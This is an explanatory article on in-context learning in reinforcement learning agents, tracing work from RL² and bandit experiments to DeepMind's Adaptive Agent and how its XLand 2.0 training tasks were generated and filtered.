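# In-Context Learning Acquired by Reinforcement: DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

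## Learning by changing weights and learning from memory

The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, is a neural network that controls an avatar in a simulated 3D world. DeepMind published it in January 2023, after training it from scratch by trial and error on tasks from a computer-generated pool of 25 billion. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) claim in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that this training produced "a general in-context learning algorithm". The trained agent improves at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts, about as fast as practised human players, without any change to the network's weights.

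A network ordinarily improves because a training program changes its parameters, and it stops improving when the training stops. The claim about AdA depends on a network being able to store what it has learned somewhere other than its parameters.

### Weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation made up of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to other units. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations last only as long as the calculation uses them.

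Training changes a network's weights. A program measures the error in the network's output, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) call this process in-weight learning.

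A network with fixed weights always produces the same output from the same input. If it is to behave differently after new experience, the experience has to become part of the input. One way to arrange this is to feed some activations back in. A recurrent network does this at every step t, computing a memory h from the previous memory and the new input x:

h(t) = f_W( h(t−1), x(t) )

Here W stands for the weights. The function f_W never changes, but h does.

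A simple example shows that this is enough for learning. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that usually pays out and one that seldom does. An agent's memory is a single number that starts at zero. The agent adds 1 whenever the left button pays out or the right one fails to, and subtracts 1 in the opposite cases. It presses left when the number is positive, right when it is negative, and either button when it is zero. After twenty presses, an agent following this rule will almost always have settled on the better button. If the buttons are swapped and the memory is reset to zero, the same rule leads the agent to settle on the other one.

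Real networks can do the same with many numbers instead of one. In the neuroscience study *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, a recurrent network received only its latest choice and the outcome. Its weights stayed fixed during each session of 500 choices, so any learning from one choice to the next had to happen in its activity, which carried the history of earlier choices and outcomes.

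Learning from memory is fast, but what is learned is lost when the memory is cleared. Russin and colleagues compare it to a violinist who may need 10,000 hours to master the violin but can quickly infer how a mandolin's strings relate to one another when handed one for the first time.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Nobody gives the agent the correct answer. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the work that led to AdA, uses a racing game as an example. The actions are steering, changing speed and braking, and the reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 at every other moment. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over its next actions. In AdA, that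 rule is the neural network.

Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99 in the racing game, a finish after 100 steps gives a return of about 0.37, while a finish after 200 steps gives about 0.13. The best policy therefore drives fast, even though a slow finish gives the same reward. The value of a situation is the average return the policy will collect from there. Value estimates help when rewards arrive late, because training can reinforce an action that leads from a low-value situation to a high-value one long before the reward arrives.

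The racing driver can see more or less everything that matters. AdA often cannot. On the project's website Bauer and colleagues show four tasks that look exactly alike on the first step, with the same world, the same objects and the same number of hidden rules. The rules themselves differ, so what works in one task may fail in another, and the agent can find out only by interacting with the objects. Problems like this are partially observable: the current observation leaves out something that the right action depends on. A policy that responds only to the present camera image would have to start all four tasks in the same way and would have no means of using what it then discovered. The policy has to depend on the history of observations o, actions a and rewards r:

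π( a(t) | o(1), a(1), r(1), …, o(t) )

Past rewards belong in that history because an agent in a new task may not know what earns reward there, as *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) points out. AdA receives its previous action and reward along with each new image.

### Attention and the context window

A recurrent network has to compress its whole history into a memory of fixed size. A transformer, the type of network used in AdA and most large language models, keeps a separate record for each step. A step is a token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model and a moment of experience in AdA.

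At each step the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a content list v. (The usual name for v is "value", which has nothing to do with value in reinforcement learning.) It compares the present query with the key of every step it can reach, converts the comparisons into shares that add up to 1, and takes the average of the contents in those proportions:

shareᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

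output = Σᵢ shareᵢ vᵢ

The product q·kᵢ is large when the query and the key match well (in practice a constant rescales it). Suppose the agent is looking at a purple cube, and forty steps ago a purple cube vanished when it touched a wall. A suitably trained network can give that earlier step a large share and so use its outcome in the present calculation. The weights determine how the network forms its queries and keys. The shares are activations, which depend on the agent's history.

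A transformer repeats this operation over several layers. Its context window is the input it can take in at once, which was 2,048 tokens for the language model GPT-3. A program can store the activations from past steps so that later steps can attend to them without recalculating them. This store is the memory in which AdA learns. Once a step has dropped out of the store, it can affect behaviour only through its influence on later activations.

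### Learning from a prompt

Language models get their weights from pretraining on very large amounts of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this way. They then gave it tasks only through its input text, the prompt. In the few-shot version, the prompt typically held 10 to 100 worked examples followed by an unfinished one, and the weights stayed fixed.

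A made-up prompt shows what the examples contribute:

> dovak: river, mipple: spoon, tarsh: ladder, mipple:

A capable model continues with "spoon". The words on the left are made up, so pretraining cannot have stored the pairing in the weights. If the prompt pairs "mipple" with "ladder" instead, the continuation changes too. But the model can translate the French word "chat" as "cat" from its weights, with no examples.

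The two sources can also conflict. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained small transformers on pairs of items and labels, then showed them sequences in which a familiar item came with a new label. Networks trained evenly on many items gave the new label, while those that had mostly seen a few items repeatedly gave the old one.

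In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in its input or memory, without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues introduced the term for language models. *Nested Learning (2025)* objects that later formal treatments narrowed it to transformers trained to predict the next token. In the wider sense, the term applies to AdA, which was not pretrained on text.

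Almost any model responds to its input, so a definition of in-context learning has to require more than that. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, require the context to contain evidence that the model can use to adapt its later decisions to the task. An agent that walks to a red cube because its instructions name one has not learned in this sense, but an agent that tries the red cube, gets no reward and goes to the blue one next time has learned. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning (2025)* similarly excludes agents that pursue a given goal without improving. These definitions don't settle whether a network works out a new task from scratch or recognises one that resembles its training, and Brown and colleagues meant their term to cover both.

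### Outer and inner learning

Meta-learning is learning how to learn. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs is of little use for telling cats from horses. Hoppmann and Scholz describe an alternative in which the network trains on many small problems of this kind, with perhaps ten pictures per animal, and is judged by how well it tells apart a new pair of animals after seeing a few examples.

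Meta-reinforcement learning applies the idea to agents that act. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef that has to cook in customers' homes, where every kitchen has a different layout and the pots may be in any cabinet. Learning each kitchen from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. Practising in a single training kitchen would teach the robot to cook, but not to adapt to a new kitchen. Meta-reinforcement learning trains it across many kitchens and rewards it for becoming competent quickly in each. The robot could learn where people tend to keep pots and which cabinets to open first. It could also learn to remember what it found.

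Two kinds of learning are going on here. The training program draws a task, lets the agent make several attempts with its memory running, and adds up the rewards. It then adjusts the weights to raise this quantity:

J(W) = average over tasks of ( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

Outer learning adjusts the agent's weights to increase its total reward across all attempts at a task. Inner learning happens in the agent's memory between the first attempt and the last. When tasks call for different behaviour, weights that make the agent investigate early and then use what it finds score better than weights that produce the same behaviour in every task. Over enough tasks, outer learning can therefore build a learning procedure that no programmer wrote. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes this arrangement as a slow algorithm that sets the weights of a fast one, whose state is stored in the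 activations.

The two procedures need not resemble each other. According to *From Frege to chatGPT (2024)*, the inner one can have its own learning rate, way of updating and built-in biases; the paper also calls it "mesa-optimization", a label whose fit is in dispute. For AdA the difference in speed is enormous. Outer learning took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors, counting a week for a smaller network that helped to train it, while inner learning takes minutes. (Some meta-learning methods change weights in the inner process as well. AdA's does not.)

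Meta-learning allows quick adaptation, but Beck and colleagues note that it needs far more training data than ordinary learning. It may also work poorly on other kinds of tasks, because the procedure it produces is fitted to the training tasks.

Pretraining on text can also count as outer learning, although its usual purpose is just to predict text. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers (2025)* argues that next-token prediction has exactly the form that meta-learning requires, because the correct answer follows each guess one step later. The writer of a few-shot prompt supplies the examples, whereas AdA has to obtain its evidence by acting. If it never brings the right two objects together, its memory will contain no information about what they do. The outer process therefore also has to teach AdA to explore.

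### Trials and episodes

A trial is one attempt at a task. In AdA's world, a trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, depending on the task, and then the world returns to its starting state. An episode is a series of trials at the same task, with one to six trials per episode during training. The agent's memory persists between trials and is cleared only when the episode ends. If the agent destroys an object it needs in the first trial, the object is back in place in the second, and the agent's memory still holds a record of what went wrong.

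Discounting also continues across resets, so a reward in the third trial still counts towards the return of an action in the first. Later rewards can therefore make up for reward lost to exploration in the first trial. AdA receives the number of remaining trials as an input, so its behaviour can depend on how much time is left to use a discovery. Zero-shot performance is how well it does on the first trial of an unseen task, and few-shot performance is how well it does after a few trials. For language models, the same terms usually refer to the number of examples in the prompt.

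Many papers use "trial" and "episode" the other way round from AdA. Duan and colleagues call a single attempt an episode and the whole series a trial. Beck and colleagues do the same, and also call the series a lifetime. The AdA paper notes the reversal in a footnote and explains that its use of "trial" matches research on human behaviour. *Been There, Done That (2018)* follows the same usage as AdA, with episodes of ten trials. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement (2026)*, on language models, uses "episode" for a single attempt and accumulates the record of earlier attempts in the prompt. "The agent adapts within one episode" can therefore mean learning across several attempts in one paper and within a single attempt in another.

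## 2016 to 2021: recurrent networks that learned to explore

In November 2016, two groups independently published almost the same method for training an agent to learn in its memory. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called it RL². Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, at DeepMind, described it in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. AdA uses the same method on a far larger scale, with a transformer in place of the recurrent network.

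### The recipe

Wang and colleagues started from a method that Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had published in 2001. Hochreiter's recurrent network predicted the outputs of an unknown mathematical function, and at each step it received the correct answer for its previous prediction. After training on many functions, it could learn a new one with its weights fixed. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies correct answers, so Wang and colleagues instead gave the network its previous action and the reward that followed.

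Duan and colleagues also give the network a signal when a trial ends. In both versions, the network keeps its memory throughout an episode, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the episode's total reward.

This setup gives the network no instructions on whether or how to explore. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the need to explore as implicit in the objective. The reward input is essential. When Wang and colleagues removed only that input, their networks performed at chance.

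### Bandits

Both groups tested the recipe on bandit problems, which extend the two-button machine from the previous section to several buttons, called arms. Each arm pays out with its own unknown probability, and each press is one trial. Decades of research have produced good bandit algorithms, which can be compared with a trained network. One of them, the Gittins index, rates each arm by its record so far and the value of learning more about it. Under certain conditions, pressing the arm with the highest rating is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other strategy has a higher expected reward, given the prior distribution of tasks and everything observed so far.

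Duan and colleagues drew the payout probabilities evenly from between 0 and 1. These are some of their average total rewards over 1,000 new problems:

| Presses | Arms | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can score slightly higher than the Gittins index on the shorter problems because the index is optimal for an endless series of discounted rewards, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 presses, RL² scores about 25 points lower. To find out why, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it then did as well as that strategy. The network could therefore carry out a better learning procedure, but outer learning from reward alone had failed to find it.

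RL² showed a similar pattern in random problems with ten situations and five actions, where each action also affects which situation comes next. It beat the best hand-designed method by 156.2 to 150.2 with 10 trials per task, but lost by 1,913.7 to 1,973.9 with 100.

Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks that share a hidden regularity. In one set, the payout probabilities of two arms always added up to 1, so pressing either arm gave information about both. The learned procedure reflected assumptions that held in the training tasks, so networks trained on such pairs did better on them than networks trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent.

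Another of their tasks tested whether the network would give up immediate reward for information. One of eleven arms gave a reward of 5, and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm (0.2 meant arm two). Each episode allowed five presses. Pressing the eleventh arm first yields 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten, but the remaining four presses can then yield 5 each. The expected total is 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until the best is found. The trained network pressed the informative arm once and then the best arm four times.

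Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, never presses the eleventh arm. It picks one task at random from those still plausible, in proportion to their probability, and presses the arm that pays best in that task, which is never the eleventh.

### Mazes, monkeys and the prefrontal cortex

Duan and colleagues also placed an agent in 3D mazes with only a camera image as input, and gave it two trials in each maze to reach a target. After training on 1,000 small mazes, the agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first trial of a new maze and 39.1 in the second. In mazes nearly twice as wide, which it had never trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. These averages exclude the few trials in which it failed. The agent did not improve further with more trials, and in the small mazes it needed 43.9 steps in the fifth. It sometimes forgot where the target was and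 searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the runs varied greatly.

Wang and colleagues cite a similar result by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues, whose agent took about 100 steps to find a goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such drop.

Wang and colleagues also adapted a 1949 experiment in which Harry Harlow repeatedly offered a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Practised monkeys had to guess on the first trial but chose correctly from the second trial on. Wang and colleagues showed their network pairs of photographs that it had not seen in training. Whichever photograph the network picked first, it chose the rewarded one from then on, but only 43% of training runs reached this level even with the best settings.

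A task from neuroscience distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. Suppose an action usually leads to place A but this time leads to place B, where there is a reward. A model-free learner tends to repeat the action because a reward followed it, while a model-based learner switches to the action that it has learned usually leads to B. Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm for outer learning, yet the trained network's choices fit the model-based pattern. They caution that a model-free procedure can produce the same choices if its memory represents the situation suitably, and they suspect that their network worked this way.

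In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain has a similar arrangement. In their model, dopamine signals slowly adjust the connections in the prefrontal cortex, and activity in that network then does the fast learning. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the model accounts for the model-based pattern and for the way animals learn faster after practice on related tasks. In 2023, the orbitofrontal study mentioned earlier added biological evidence by showing that learning across sessions relied on changes in synapses, while learning within a session relied on the network's ongoing activity. The 2018 work also became a test case in the dispute over whether such networks are learned optimizers.

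### Learning as a belief over tasks

These experiments show that the recipe can work on small problems. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains what the recipe would produce if training succeeded completely.

In a simple example, a bag holds equal numbers of fair and two-headed coins. In each episode, a program draws a coin and tosses it several times, and a network has to predict each toss. Of the episodes that begin with heads, two-thirds involve a two-headed coin, so the second toss comes up heads in 5/6 of them. The network's input doesn't identify the coin, so its best prediction after one head is a 5/6 chance of another. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the same number. Nobody has to program the rule into the network, because the frequencies in the training data already follow it.

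An agent that acts needs a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible task θ. The belief starts at the prior, which here is how often the training program draws each task. After action a brings observation o and reward r, the belief changes to

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(o, r | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Tasks in which this outcome was likely gain probability, and the others lose it. (The notation leaves out the agent's current situation in the world.) With n steps left, the highest expected reward the agent can achieve is

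Vₙ(b) = max over a of E[ r + Vₙ₋₁(b′) ], with V₀ = 0

where E is the average over outcomes, weighted by how probable the belief makes them. The term Vₙ₋₁(b′) makes exploration worthwhile: an action that earns little now may lead to a belief from which the agent can earn more later.

This calculation is intractable outside simple cases, but Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to the optimum would behave as if it had carried it out. Its memory need not store the full history, only a summary that is enough for prediction, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. To predict the flips of a coin with an unknown bias, for example, the network needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far.

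Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the optimum. Whether it does depends on the network, its memory and the tasks, and it did not when RL² was trained on 50-armed bandits.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a room contains three spheres, only one of which gives a reward, and the agent has time to reach one sphere per trial. With a single trial it can only guess, so its best possible success rate is 1/3. With two trials, it guesses right the first time in a third of cases and then repeats its choice. Otherwise two spheres remain, and it picks the right one half the time:

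1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

With three trials, two failures are enough to identify the right sphere, so the last trial can always succeed. The best possible success rate on the last trial is therefore 1/3 with one trial, 2/3 with two and 1 with three.

No agent could achieve a first-trial success rate above 1/3. Later scores measure how well the agent uses its memory. An agent with no memory stays at 1/3, while one that repeats a successful choice but forgets which spheres failed reaches 5/9 in the second trial and 19/27, or about 0.70, in the third.

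In that example exploring costs nothing, because every first guess is equally good. Now suppose that a safe option pays 0.6 per trial, and an unknown one pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with even odds. With one trial, the agent should take the safe option, which pays 0.6 against an expected 0.5. With eight trials, it should try the unknown option first. Half the time it will collect 1 in all eight trials. The other half it gets nothing once and takes the safe option for the remaining seven:

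1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × (0 + 7 × 0.6) = 6.1

Taking the safe option every time yields 4.8. Even with only two trials, exploring yields more than playing safe, 1.3 compared with 1.2. But it always lowers the expected reward of the first trial, from 0.6 to 0.5. An agent trained on single trials should therefore learn to play safe, and a better explorer can have a worse zero-shot score. DeepMind later tested this trade-off in AdA. The safe option is also best, no matter how many trials remain, if rewards are discounted so that each trial counts for less than a third as much as the one before.

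The explorer also takes a risk, because half the time it ends up with 4.2, less than the guaranteed 4.8. A Bayes-optimal agent ignores this risk because it considers only the expected total. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) contrasts such agents with people, who are sensitive to risk and dislike not knowing the odds.

### How close trained networks come to the optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, all 20 steps long. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task. The networks' predictions were almost identical to those of the optimal agents, and the networks earned almost the same reward in the bandit tasks.

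Two systems can behave alike but compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of a trained network and the optimal agent. They gave both the same history and trained a small translator network to convert the trained network's memory into the optimal agent's state. When they ran the optimal agent from the translated state, its output closely matched the trained network's.

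Translating the optimal predictor's states into the trained network's states was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks store more than they need. The optimal predictor ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts of heads and tails are the same. A trained network may have a different state for each order, in which case the counts don't determine which state the translation should produce.

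This is good evidence that the networks' memories contained the right statistics, but weaker evidence about how the networks used them. In the bandit tasks, the translator could match even untrained networks' states to the optimal agent's, probably because a large random network is in a different state after nearly every history. Training made the networks produce the right output from each state. They also needed a long enough memory, since networks without recurrence that saw only the last few steps did much worse. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not reach it.

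### The position in 2021

*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reported that recurrent meta-learners performed almost as well as the best algorithms on simple reinforcement learning tasks, and left complex tasks to future research. In 2021, DeepMind published one project with a very broad range of tasks and another whose tasks had deep hidden rules.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, which generates 3D worlds and games for up to three players. The agent receives a goal, such as getting a black pyramid near a yellow sphere, and has two minutes to keep it satisfied for as long as possible. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve, and it could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without training on either. Its zero-shot ability was broad, although satisfying a goal for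 a single moment was enough to earn some reward.

The XLand agent had one trial per task and could not observe its reward, but it did experiment. When its goal was to put a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping those two apart, it shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds until they met the goal. But it knew the goal and could see whether it had succeeded. To get much better at a particular new task, it needed 100 million more steps of training, which changed its weights and took about 30 minutes.

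Even this depended on two measures, without which the agent learned no meaningful behaviour. The training program tried each candidate task ten times and kept it only if the agent seldom scored high but usually beat random actions, and if random actions would not have scored well. Early in training, the program also rewarded the agent for satisfying a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged it to keep changing the world.

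*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents could discover hidden rules over repeated trials. The player dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. Each episode has ten trials, each with three stones and twelve potions. The potions' effects, called the chemistry, stay the same throughout an episode and change in the next. The 167,424 possible chemistries share regularities. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects.

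A simple heuristic that dips stones at random until they reach their top value scored 145.7. An ideal observer that tracks how likely each possible chemistry is scored 284.4. After 20 billion training steps, DeepMind's two agents scored 140.2 and 156.2. The higher-scoring agent, which had a transformer, used no fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first, even though its own actions had by then revealed most of the chemistry.

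Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause. The transformer agent scored 155.4 in a symbolic version of the game, which had no images and required no movement, so vision and movement were not the main obstacle. When they gave it the chemistry as an input, it came close to the ideal observer. It also came close without this input when it was trained to predict facts about the stones, potions and chemistry as well as to earn reward. As with RL² on 50-armed bandits, the network could represent a much better procedure than it had learned from reward alone.

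Sparse reward was one reason the recipe looked hard to scale. An untrained agent in a complex world gets no reward in most trials, so outer learning has nothing to reinforce. In 3D Alchemy, neither agent scored above zero until Wang and colleagues had trained it on a single chemistry, with extra rewards for using potions.

Varied tasks made training harder. Remembering what a potion did is useful only to an agent that can already pick up a stone and dip it, so outer learning cannot reinforce inner learning until the agent has these basic skills. By then the agent may have settled into a habit that works tolerably in every task, such as dipping at random, and small steps towards inferring the rules may earn little extra reward. More variety can also mean more histories to distinguish. Ortega and colleagues note that if every history requires a different response, the number a network must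 distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the episode. XLand 2.0, in which DeepMind trained AdA, combined generated worlds with hidden rules and repeated trials, so AdA faced both problems.

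## January 2023: the XLand 2.0 tasks and how training tasks were chosen

The hidden rules of XLand 2.0, inspired by those of Alchemy, allow far more tasks than any agent could work through. At any given moment, an agent would learn little from most of them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* therefore describes a task generator and two procedures for choosing among the tasks.

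### What a task contains

A task combines a world with a game. The world is a rectangular area enclosed by walls. A program fills it with square tiles at different heights, some of them ramps, then places the objects and the agent. Stooke and colleagues estimated that a nine-by-nine grid has more than 10¹⁶ layouts in which a player can reach at least half of the area.

Each object is a black, purple or yellow cube, sphere, pyramid or wall-shaped block, which makes twelve kinds. The agent can carry objects or push them with its body.

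The game consists of a goal and usually some production rules. The goal is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false at each moment. It uses one of four relations:

| Relation | True when |
| --- | --- |
| touching(a, b) | a and b are in contact |
| near(a, b) | a and b are at most 1 metre apart |
| hold(a, b) | player a is holding b |
| see(a, b) | player a can see b, or nothing blocks the line between objects a and b |

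A goal can also be the negation of one of these, such as keeping two spheres out of each other's line of sight. The agent always receives the goal as input.

The agent earns reward on every frame in which the goal holds. A trial has a fixed length of 10 to 40 seconds and does not end when the agent succeeds. In a 20-second trial, an agent that reaches the goal after 15 seconds and keeps it satisfied collects reward for 5 seconds. If it reaches the goal after 5 seconds, it collects reward for 15. An agent that has found a solution can therefore still improve by carrying it out faster. The agent chooses an action 7.5 times per second, or 75 to 300 times per trial. It faces a random direction after every reset, so replaying an exact sequence of movements would not work.

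A production rule has a condition, which is also a predicate, and a list of objects. For example:

touching(black cube, yellow sphere) → purple pyramid

When the cube and the sphere touch, the simulator removes both and creates a purple pyramid. If a rule's list of new objects is empty, the simulator only removes the original objects.

Goals in the original XLand could join several relations with "and" and "or". XLand 2.0 allows only one relation per goal, because production rules can serve the same purpose. If one rule creates an object that another rule needs, the agent has to complete two steps in order. If two rules create the same object, the agent can use either one.

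### Three ways of hiding a rule

The designers can show the agent a rule in full or hide it in one of three ways. For the rule above, the agent would receive the following:

| Hidden part | What the agent receives |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | touching(black cube, yellow sphere) → purple pyramid |
| The whole rule | only the information that a rule exists |
| An object, here the yellow sphere | touching(black cube, ?1) → purple pyramid |
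| The relation | ?1(black cube, yellow sphere) → purple pyramid |

When an object is hidden, the same numbered placeholder replaces it in every rule of the task. If "?1" appears in two rules, the agent can tell that both need the same unknown object.

When rules are hidden, the agent has to experiment, because tasks that look the same can call for different actions. If every rule were visible, a good enough agent could work out which objects to combine before it moved. It would still have to find them, and more trials might make it faster, but it would not need to test the rules.

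The four tasks on the project's website look alike, but their solutions differ widely. Each has three hidden rules. One task requires the agent only to bring together two objects of the same colour, and another requires it to trigger all three rules. In a third, two of the rules lead to situations from which the agent cannot recover. In the hardest, the agent has to destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube. Otherwise the sphere and the cube destroy each other as soon as there is a clear line between them. Bauer and colleagues say that even human players find it hard to notice what is going on.

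### Wrong Pair Disappears

One of the 58 probe tasks, which the team wrote by hand, shows what an agent has to infer. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains no black cube at the start. There are two rules, both completely hidden. If A, B and C stand for the three objects that matter, the rules are:

touching(A, B) → black cube

touching(C, B) → nothing

The agent needs object B to make the cube. If it brings C to B, both vanish, and the agent can no longer succeed in that trial.

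An easier version of the task hides only the rules' input objects. The agent receives touching(?1, ?2) → black cube and touching(?3, ?2) → nothing. Before moving, it can infer that one pair makes the cube, another pair vanishes, and the two pairs share one object.

Suppose that the world contains only these three objects and that the agent has time to try more than one pair. It has no reason to prefer any of the three pairs. A third of the time it tries A with B and succeeds. A third of the time it tries C with B and loses both. Otherwise it tries A with C, nothing happens, and it has to choose between the two remaining pairs at even odds. Its best possible success rate in the first trial is therefore

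1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2

In the second trial, an agent that remembers the first can always succeed. If C and B vanished, the cube must come from combining A with one of those two. The agent can touch A to C, which does no harm, and then touch A to B. An agent without memory would still succeed only half the time.

The actual task is much harder. Because the rules are fully hidden, the agent doesn't know that they depend on touching, or that the two rules share an object. The terrain limits its view and has drops it can go down but not back up, so it can also fail by collecting objects in the wrong order.

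### How the generator builds a task

Hand-written tasks are useful for testing, but training needs far more of them. The generator for single-player tasks works as follows:

1. It draws a goal at random: a relation, the two things it applies to, and whether to negate it.
2. It adds a chain of one to four production rules, which the agent has to trigger in order to obtain the objects in the goal.
3. It places the objects needed for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten distractors, which are objects that play no part in the chain or the goal.
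4. It adds dead-end rules. These use up distractors or objects that the agent needs, and they create only distractors.
5. It draws a hiding mask, which determines how and where to hide information about the rules.

A made-up result might look like this:

> Goal: hold(agent, yellow cube)
>
> Chain: touching(black cube, yellow sphere) → purple pyramid, black sphere
>
> Chain: near(purple pyramid, black sphere) → yellow cube
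>
> Dead end: near(yellow sphere, purple cube) → purple sphere

The world starts with a black cube, a yellow sphere and some distractors, including a purple cube. If the agent carries the yellow sphere within a metre of the purple cube, it loses the sphere. There is no other yellow sphere, so the agent can earn no reward in that trial. Bauer and colleagues included dead ends to discourage agents from triggering every rule they can.

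The example also shows why reward is sparse. The agent earns nothing for completing the first step of the chain or for picking up the right objects. An agent moving at random would have to complete both steps, avoid the dead end and then pick up the cube before it received any reward.

To make a two-player task, the generator starts from a single-player one and replaces some mentions of the first player with mentions of the second. Both players get the same goal, but each has a separate hiding mask, so one player may know a rule that the other has to discover, perhaps by watching.

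### Possible tasks and sampled tasks

Bauer and colleagues estimate that the goals and rules allow at least 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks. They assume at most five rules, three new objects per rule and 20 objects in the world. They do not count different world layouts, which would make the number larger.

AdA could never have met most of these tasks, because the team drew fixed pools in advance. This was more efficient than generating tasks during training, and it reduced variance. They used pools of two sizes:

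| Worlds | Games | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

The 25 billion figure comes from combining every game with every world. A new world changes where the agent has to go and what it can see, but not the rules it has to discover, so the larger pool contains half a million distinct sets of rules. That is a tiny sample of 10⁴⁰, though agents trained on the larger pool scored higher than agents trained on the smaller one.

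AdA did not train on most of the pool either. The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps. Even if every trial had lasted the minimum of 75 steps, that would be about 1.3 billion trials, enough to try roughly 5% of the tasks in the pool once. The choice of training tasks therefore mattered a great deal.

### No-op filtering

Most tasks drawn at random are too hard or too easy for the agent at its current stage. Bauer and colleagues tried two automatic curricula, which select training tasks by how much the agent can currently learn from them.

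No-op filtering extends the method that Stooke and colleagues used in the original XLand. "No-op" is short for "no operation", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. When the training program draws a task from the pool, it runs the current agent on the task ten times, for a single trial each. It also does ten runs with a policy that never acts. AdA trains on the task only if the two sets of scores pass four tests.

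The table applies the published thresholds to two invented tasks. Each score is the fraction of the trial during which the goal held. Doing nothing always scores 0 in both tasks. In task X, the agent scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three runs and 0 in the other seven. In task Y, it scores between 0.5 and 0.9 in eight runs and 0 in the other two.

| Requirement | Task X | Task Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best do-nothing score is at most 1.1 | 0: pass | 0: pass |
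| At most five agent scores reach 0.4 | one: pass | eight: fail |
| At least one agent score is 0.01 above the best do-nothing score, or at least three are 0.01 below the worst | three above: pass | eight above: pass |
| The agent's best and worst scores differ by at least 0.01 | 0.6: pass | 0.9: pass |

The program accepts task X, which the agent can sometimes solve, and rejects task Y as too easy. A task on which the agent scored 0 in all ten runs would fail the last two tests, and the program would reject it as too hard.

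The limit of 1.1 is puzzling. If a score is the fraction of the trial for which the goal holds, it can't exceed 1, so this test never rejects a task. Tasks in which the goal already holds at the start can then enter training, as long as the agent undoes the goal often enough. Such tasks teach an agent when to leave things alone. In the probe task Don't Act, for example, the agent receives reward from the start and stops receiving it if it touches or lifts either of the two objects.

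No-op filtering evaluates a task by single trials, which is a weakness when the agent learns over several. In the three-sphere room from the previous section, the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial, so even an agent that has mastered the task succeeds in only a third of first trials. If each success scores at least 0.4 and each failure 0, the task passes the filter about nine times in ten, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Conversely, the filter rejects a task that the agent never solves on the first trial, even if the agent would solve it on the fourth.

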